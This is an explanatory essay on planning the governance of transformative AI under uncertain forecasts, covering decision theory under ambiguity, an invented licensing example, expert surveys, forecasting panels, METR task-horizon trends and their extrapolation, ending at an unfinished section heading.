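# Planning the governance of transformative AI when forecasts are uncertain

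## Forecasts, plans and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, AI companies and research groups are already planning for it with measures such as licences for developers, limits on who may use the most capable systems, and agreements between states. Many of these planners justify their plans with a forecast. Some argue that the state should act now because the technology will come soon, and others that it should wait because the technology is a long way off. But forecasters disagree about the date by decades, and laws bind people for a long time. Whether a forecast can justify such a plan depends partly on the evidence for the forecast and partly on aims, rules for choosing between options, and the authority to decide, none of which a forecast contains.

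### The basic terms

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky also listed developments that would probably meet it. AI systems might be able to do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Or an application of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky conceded that the definition leaves plenty of room for judgement.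 Open Philanthropy later published a short note stressing that it meant a far larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

The term overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy institute RAND, uses AGI to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it.) AGI is therefore defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effects on the world. A system that was brilliant at designing experiments but poor at everything else could transform society without being general, while a general system that was never used outside the company that built it might transform very little.

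Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may well move faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

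A forecast is a statement about what will happen by a certain date, usually with a probability, such as "a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040". A conditional forecast is a statement about what will happen if somebody takes a given action, such as passing a licensing law. The difference matters more here than in weather forecasting because transformative AI is defined by its effects, and governance is meant to change those effects. Any forecast of its arrival therefore already includes a guess about what governments will do.

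Many forecasts rest on a scientific model, a set of equations or rules that turns assumptions and data into projections. Some models of AI progress, for example, extend the growth of computing power until it reaches an estimate of the human brain's capacity. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight wrote that a theory describes what would happen under simplified conditions, which never hold exactly. He thought physicists could still use their theories because they knew how to correct for what was omitted, but he complained that economists tended to forget the simplifications and draw policy conclusions directly from theory.

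A plan is a set of actions over time, with people responsible for them, meant to reach stated aims. A licensing law with an agency to enforce it is a plan, whereas a parliamentary resolution in favour of safe AI only states an aim. Planners often prepare or test a plan using scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures, with or without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

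People easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning when the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown, gives the example of *AI 2027*. This story of very rapid AI progress was meant to illustrate an early arrival, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. The essay warns that if 2027 passes without transformative AI, critics may treat the whole concern as refuted.

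### Why governance has long horizons

Laws, institutions and treaties take years to build. A legislature has to draft a bill and find a majority for it, and any agency the law creates then has to hire people who understand the technology it will supervise. A treaty requires the same kind of work in several countries at once. All three usually remain in place after the people who created them have left office.

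Smaller projects are slow too. Forethought estimates that a book takes about five years to have real influence, and says that founding a research field or rising through a government produces results only after several years. The essay treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline for such work, because a plan that matures afterwards will probably not suit the changed world. Forecasts therefore appeal to people who must start years in advance and want to know how long they have.

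Forethought argues against waiting until the date becomes clear, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only blunt measures remain. This is a judgement about how AI will develop. The case against waiting is strongest for things that are slow to build, such as a competent regulator. It is weaker for aid to displaced workers, which Sarma and colleagues would let governments adjust as they observe changes in the labour market.

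Long horizons bring a further difficulty because people living in the future will unavoidably shape it through their own decisions, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) observe in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of policies whose effects reach decades ahead. They therefore give long-term analysis the modest aim of choosing near-term actions that shape the options open to later generations. A licensing law passed this year can determine whether the legislators of 2045 inherit an agency with trained staff and legal powers or one that has lost the public's trust, but it cannot settle their AI policy for them.

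### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

"We do not know when transformative AI will arrive" can describe quite different states of knowledge. Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones, so it can predict its total losses fairly well by pooling them. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of transformative AI looks like one of these cases. Karnofsky counts only two comparable transitions in about ten thousand years, which is far too few to yield a frequency.

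Knight conceded, however, that a person facing a single isolated case will express their opinion as a probability and act on it like any other. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage later built on this idea by showing that if a person's bets follow certain consistency rules, an observer can infer numerical probabilities from them, even for events without any statistics. On this view, what Knight called uncertainty is risk with personal probabilities, and a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 would be willing to take either side of an even bet on it.

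In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, attacked this view with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Someone will draw one ball at random. The player chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". The payoffs, in dollars, are these:

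| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Each preference seems sensible by itself. In the first choice, the chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. In the second, the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be anything from one third to one.

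No set of probabilities fits both choices, though. If the player's probabilities for red, black and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*, preferring the bet on red to the bet on black requires *r* > *b*. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*. The contradiction remains if the prize is bigger. The choices also break one of Savage's rules, the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two bets must not depend on outcomes where both pay the same. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair both bets pay the same on yellow.

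Ellsberg gathered his answers informally and wanted controlled experiments, although he could cite one, by J. S. Chipman, that supported him. He thought it important that many people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Others, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms, and Howard Raiffa was inclined to think that the violators needed more practice. The urn example is therefore good evidence that thoughtful people treat known and unknown chances differently, but decision theorists still disagree about whether rules for choosing should allow this.

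Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information about how likely things are, and on how far the sources agree. Ambiguity can be high even where evidence is plentiful, if that evidence is contradictory. He named the results of research and development as a typical case, and suggested that one sign of ambiguity is wide variation in people's expectations. AI forecasting clearly shows this sign. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risks.

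Yet the urn is a tidy place. The player knows the possible colours, the way the draw works and the value of the prize, and lacks a single number. A ministry planning for transformative AI lacks much more. For this condition Lempert and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty, which they define as the state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

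- the right model of how the main forces will shape the future;
- the probabilities to put on the model's uncertain quantities;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

The words "cannot agree on" mean that groups as well as individuals can be deeply uncertain. If a minister is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 and the leader of the opposition is sure that it will not arrive before 2060, their parliament is deeply uncertain even though neither of them has any doubt. Better evidence might settle a disagreement about probabilities, but it would not settle one about values, such as whether the loss of new medicines matters more than the danger of new weapons.

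### The argument in its simplest form

Many proposals for governing AI rest on the argument that "transformative AI will probably arrive by year X, therefore we should adopt plan Y." The conclusion does not follow, because a forecast of what will happen does not by itself establish what we should do. "It will probably rain by noon, therefore take an umbrella" also relies on unstated assumptions, but everyone accepts that umbrellas keep off rain, that they are light to carry and that it is pleasant to stay dry. For an AI licensing law, people dispute the corresponding assumptions that the law would work, that its burdens would be small and that its aims are worth pursuing.

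Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions, because their choices also depend on their values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently, while the head of a laboratory and a research funder may differ in how quickly they can act.

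Even the first half of the argument is imprecise. "Arrive" may refer to a capability in a laboratory or to a changed economy. Giving a single year also leaves out how widely the forecaster has spread the probability across years, and Forethought expects most listeners to hear "four years" as "between three and five". The opposite argument, that transformative AI is probably far off and governments should therefore wait, is no better. Waiting is also a course of action with drawbacks, and the case for it also depends on assumptions about what will happen in the meantime.

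The question, then, is which further premises the argument needs, and whether anyone can supply them while the forecasts remain in dispute.

### An invented example

A hypothetical government must choose between two policies. It can introduce strict licensing now, requiring permission to train or release the most capable AI systems. Or it can wait for demonstrated harm, passing no special law until someone has shown that such a system has done serious damage. Transformative AI may arrive within 5 years (the Early world), in 6 to 20 years (Middle), or later or never (Late).

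The numbers in the example are invented and are not estimates about real AI or real laws. The scores measure the overall value of the result to the country, counting both protection from harm and lost benefits. Higher scores are better, and ten points are worth the same anywhere on the scale. Two groups of forecasters advise the government. One gives a short forecast, which puts most weight on an early arrival of transformative AI, and the other gives a long forecast, which puts most weight on a late one.

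| | Early (within 5 years) | Middle (6 to 20 years) | Late (later or never) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of strict licensing now | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Score of waiting for demonstrated harm | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Probability, short forecast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability, long forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the Early world, licensing does well because the rules are in place when the country needs them, and waiting does very badly because the first demonstrated harm may be enormous. In the Late world, licensing has restricted the industry for years to guard against a danger that has not come, and the country has lost benefits that waiting would have kept. In the Middle world, the two policies differ by only ten points.

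If all the ministers trusted the short forecast, they could treat their problem as one of risk, at least in Savage's sense. If they had both forecasts and no good reason to prefer either, they would be closer to Ellsberg's player, with a probability for the Early world somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Their uncertainty would be deep if they also disagreed about the scores, say because the finance minister thought 20 too generous to licensing in the Late world and the security minister thought it too harsh. The example keeps the scores fixed to isolate the dispute over probabilities, but real ministers would have to argue about every cell of the table.

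## What forecasts of transformative AI say and how they have fared

The invented government heard from two groups of forecasters. A real government can choose among many more, and a large share of them get their numbers by asking people for estimates. Some poll thousands of researchers. Others return to the same panel every few months, recruit generalists with a good record of prediction, or let anyone enter a number on a website. By November 2026, their central dates for something like human-level AI ranged from 2027 to 2098, and much of that spread came from differences in how the question was worded.

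### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. For that survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. About one in ten replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when they were published.

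The main question is by what year there will be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, so the date moved 19 years earlier in eight years. New wording cannot explain the change over the first three rounds, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. A different mix of respondents might explain some of the change.

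*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey round of 2,778 respondents, gives its main estimate on the condition that "science continues undisrupted". People who quote the estimates tend to omit this condition. A law that held back AI research would presumably count as a disruption, so a minister who cites the date in support of strict licensing is citing a forecast that assumes no such law.

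The choice of respondents matters too. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses. Their views seem to differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest that a survey with more company staff would produce an earlier date. It is hard to say whether that date would be more accurate, because company researchers see systems that nobody outside has seen but also work for firms that gain from the belief that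 transformative AI is close.

Survey analysts then have to merge 1,580 opinions into one curve. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* compares several ways of doing so. Combining the answers by their median has a high impact on the results, but the paper reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The published date therefore depends noticeably on a technical choice that even specialists cannot defend with much confidence.

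### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, meaning the point at which machines could do every occupation. Figures from Portfolio and from Sarma and colleagues show how far apart the two answers lie:

| Survey round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
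| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could surely do every occupation, and consistent answers would put the dates for the two close together. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for a delay. But Portfolio describes the question as being about when every occupation could be automated, in which case slow adoption should make no difference. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may make people think of surgeons and nursery teachers in a way that "task" does not.

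The two forecasts would favor different policies for the invented government. HLMI in 2042 is 16 years from 2026, which puts it in the Middle world, where licensing does slightly better. Full automation in 2098 falls in the Late world, where waiting does far better. A minister could therefore use the same survey to support either policy by choosing which question to quote.

Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to 15 years. Under a loose enough definition, the event has already happened. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article about the poll, 22.3 per cent answered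 that AGI already exists, while 52.4 per cent thought that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. A poll this small is poor evidence about AI, but it does show that researchers who use the same term can disagree about whether AGI already exists.

None of these thresholds is transformative AI itself, so a planner who wants a date for transformative AI also has to guess how quickly people will start using the AI systems.

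### Panels, superforecasters and open platforms

A panel consists of the same people at every round, so an observer can see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one with AI experts, and compares them with members of the public and with superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well at predicting events over months or a few years. In spring 2026 it asked about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, as measured by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. (The length of a task is the time that a human expert would need for it.) The answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

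| Group | Task length by the end of 2026 | Year in which eight-hour tasks become as likely as not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so all three groups expected it to roughly double within eight months. Reaching eight hours would then take less than two further doublings, but the groups differed by up to nine years on when that would happen.

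The institute originally reported that experts on its panel gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated, on average, that 23 per cent of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. These quantities differ, because an expert could be certain both that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that they will be wrong. The institute changed the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel.

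The experts also disagree sharply, which the average does not show. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 round in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

Forecasts only partly support superforecasters' reputation as the sceptics in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon advance as far in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent. However, the superforecasters expected AI to manage METR's eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. In the pilot study, estimates rose to 18 per cent if AI systems were to beat human researchers at month-long research projects. This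 conditional estimate is useful to planners because it ties the forecast to something a government could watch for.

Metaculus, the best known of the platforms that take predictions from anyone, combines its users' forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to state exactly what will count as AGI so that the question can be settled, and its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions. That alone probably makes its date earlier than those of the surveys. On markets where people bet real money, a long-range question ties up the stake for decades, so few people bet and a rich participant can move the price.

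Some teams, such as Samotsvety, select their forecasters by past performance. In January 2023 Samotsvety estimated a chance of about 28 per cent that AGI or transformative AI would come by 2030, with a median around 2043. It combines its members' forecasts by dropping extreme answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). In the invented example, the two groups of forecasters gave the Early world probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, which are odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of the odds is √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3. Neither rule is wrong, but the government's estimate of the chance of an early arrival differs by five percentage points depending on which one its advisers use.

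### A small group that keeps revising

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines a model with the judgement of a handful of authors and publishes its revisions every few months. The best known of them is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose central estimates have moved as follows:

| When | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
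| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, met when the company would rather lose the best human researchers in the world than its AI. The rows cover different milestones, so their dates are not all forecasts of the same event.

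The AI Futures Project's estimates have moved both later and earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 even though Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project used a new model and forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with the old one. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed more than a year of that delay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again and conceded "huge weaknesses" in their earlier reliance on METR's task lengths.

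The largest jump followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, and they guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They had published in haste and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also took the METR report seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

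### The record so far

Older predictions about the arrival of AI have a discouraging record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them and, as Sarma and colleagues recount, could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of laypeople or from predictions that had already failed. They also found that forecasters tend to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they make the prediction. The sample is rough because most of the predictions were informal and had vague targets.

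The AI Impacts surveys provide a limited check on the second finding. Respondents placed HLMI 45 years ahead in 2016 and 37 years ahead in 2022, both well outside the usual window, but 24 years ahead in 2023 and 18 years ahead at the end of 2024, both inside it. These researchers did not habitually choose dates in that window until a few years ago, so their recent answers cannot be dismissed as an old habit. However, the surveys cannot rule out that they have since acquired it.

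A good forecaster is calibrated, which means that when she gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters produce hundreds of these a year. Transformative AI will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet, so forecasts of its arrival have no resolved cases. This is Knight's problem of the unique situation again, and better scoring rules cannot solve it.

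Even the passing of a deadline would settle little. Suppose a minister trusts the short and the long forecast equally, and five years go by without transformative AI. The short forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and the long forecast 0.9. By Bayes' rule the minister's confidence in the long forecast should rise from one half to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

After five years without transformative AI, the minister would still have good reason to listen to both groups. If it did arrive within those five years, the minister's confidence in the short forecast would rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83, but too late to help the country much with planning.

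Forecasts of transformative AI can't be scored yet, so forecasters score each other on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus users and superforecasters have done well on such questions, but people who disagree about the long run often agree about the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups scored about equally well on their forecasts for 2025. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can predict next year's test results equally well and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to automated research or a changed economy, a disagreement the 2025 forecasts did not test.

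In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate. Neither side had a long-range forecasting record that could persuade the other. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

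*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it describes intermediate events. In November 2026 its graders reached opposite conclusions. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate and concluded that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real research work than the scenario implies. Between June and October, the length of task that the systems completed with 80 per cent success at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than in the scenario, so the gap was widening.

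These results conflict less than they seem to, because METR estimated the pace of progress at one company, while Naam measured the length of tasks at two others and had hardly any data from Anthropic. METR's evidence is further from everyday work than Naam's but closer to the mechanism that would make an early arrival possible. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it. The grading mostly covers 2025 and 2026, and the scenario could be about right for those years and still be wrong about what follows.

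### Several methods, one direction

Defenders of the forecasts reply that, whatever the faults of each method, the dates have moved earlier nearly everywhere. AI Impacts' respondents moved theirs by 19 years and Metaculus users by nearly 40. Even well-known sceptics now give earlier dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a prominent defender of long timelines, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, whereas before ChatGPT "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within 30 years. Sarma and colleagues consider this common direction a robust signal, although they have little confidence in the individual dates.

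Defenders of early dates also point out that recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated a factor of about two for the overall pace. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. On this view, people who discount early dates because of past forecasting errors overlook the direction of those errors.

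The argument is reasonable but has some awkward exceptions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later. If Naam is right, forecasters have overestimated how well AI does ordinary research work, while some of them underestimated the pace of progress at Anthropic. A licensing law might address either AI's ability to do research or the pace of progress.

The forecasts' common direction deserves more weight if the forecasters' errors are independent, but these forecasters are closely linked. The AI Futures Project built its original model on METR's measurements, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict those same measurements, and in November 2026 a single METR report led several prominent forecasters to revise their views within days. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic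 had redacted the most important evidence in that report, and calls the community of organisations that worry about extreme risks "a small world". Two of the people who issued warnings that month, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. Sarma and colleagues describe the methods as independent in their summary, but later warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors.

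The AI Impacts survey is the best candidate for an outside check because it reached well over a thousand researchers, most of whom presumably do not belong to this circle. They answered almost two years before the METR report. Their forecast also moved earlier, by five years in a single round, but to 2042 rather than 2027. The survey therefore gives some separate support to the shift toward earlier dates, but very little to the most alarming dates.

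Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by robustness, by which they mean how consistent and independent a signal is, and not how accurately it predicts a date:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | High | Necessary for new capabilities but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of timelines to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are a biased sample |
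| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Assumes that present methods and tests continue |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Economic impact forecasts | Low | No consensus across disciplines |

Scaling laws are the regular relations between the computing power and data that go into an AI system and how well it performs. The high mark for the shift of timelines looks generous after November 2026, when so much of the movement had one cause. Investment is also an imperfect signal, as Sarma and colleagues explain, because the companies that spend the most often make the boldest claims about dates, and a company may spend billions out of fear that a rival will get there first. A specific year, the number planners most like to quote, is among the weakest items in the ranking, and a forecast of economic effects, the closest of the six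 items to transformative AI, is no stronger.

### Planning on a broad distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should stop asking whether short or long timelines are correct and adopt a broad probability distribution over dates, because experts continue to disagree. He says that anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that equally clever and well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right. He adds that many of the experts have broad distributions, which their headline numbers don't show.

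Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Before the revision of November 2026, the most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. A planner who acted only on the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred.

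Officials faced with a range of possible dates cannot simply pick the one that suits them. Ord compares an official who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that experts give a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it will not erupt. Ord wants governments to hedge, and to put somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least prepared for that. He would also keep slow projects going. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

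His first argument assumes that the disagreeing experts are peers. The events of November 2026 give some reason to doubt this, because the METR researchers had seen evidence inside Anthropic that their critics had not. If insiders do know more, others should move their forecasts closer to the insiders' and accept a narrower range. But Anthropic has not made that evidence public, so it is reasonable for outsiders to remain uncertain about what they cannot examine.

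A broad distribution also leaves the choice of policy open. Ord's one-in-five chance for the next five years lies between the 0.1 and the 0.5 that the hypothetical government heard for its Early world, and licensing and waiting each still do badly in one of the worlds he would take seriously. He does rule out a plan that depends on a single date. Mowshowitz expects much faster progress than Ord but also wants plans that don't depend on a single date. He rejects any plan that would take too long if transformative AI arrived in 2027, and any plan that would fail if it didn't.

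## What scientific models of AI progress can support

A model of AI progress derives its date for transformative AI from stated data and equations, so a critic can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. Survey forecasts are harder to check this way because it is often unclear how respondents arrived at their dates. Some models only extend a measured trend. Others are built to represent the process behind the trend, in which researchers and computing power produce better AI, which in turn helps with the research.

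### From success rates to a date

The best-known trend is METR's task time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from one-second steps to 30-hour projects. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times was used as each task's length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times.

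For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The number *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance at a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance at a four-hour one. The horizon is not the time the AI spends working, and the chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and never solved another third.

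The next step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles in a fixed time, *D*. Kwa and colleagues estimated *D* at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and estimated *D* at 131 days for systems released since 2023. The old set had given 165 days for the same period, so changing the test shortened the estimate by 34 days.

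If a system has horizon *H*₀ at date *T*₀, the trend reaches a horizon *H* at

T = T₀ + D × log₂(H / H₀).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A month of human work is 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings away. The table projects that target and two more distant ones, counting 2,000 hours to a working year:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Date if D = 4 months | Date if D = 7 months | Difference |
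|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One working month | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 | 11 months |
| One working year | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 | 22 months |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | October 2030 | April 2034 | 42 months |

The choice of target matters as much as the doubling time, and nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to transformative AI. If the invented government chose the last row, a four-month doubling time would put it in the Early world and a seven-month one in the Middle world.

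The straight line is an assumption, because the doubling time may not stay constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, fourteen doublings take 31 months, compared with 56 at a constant doubling time. If each takes 10 per cent more time, they take 112 months. Yet the first two doublings would take 7.6, 8 or 8.4 months in the three cases, a difference far too small to detect in METR's data. METR fits an exponential because it matched the record up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve did. That is a good reason to use it for the next doubling or two, but only weak support for extending it to the fourteenth.

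### Uncertain numbers and wrong curves

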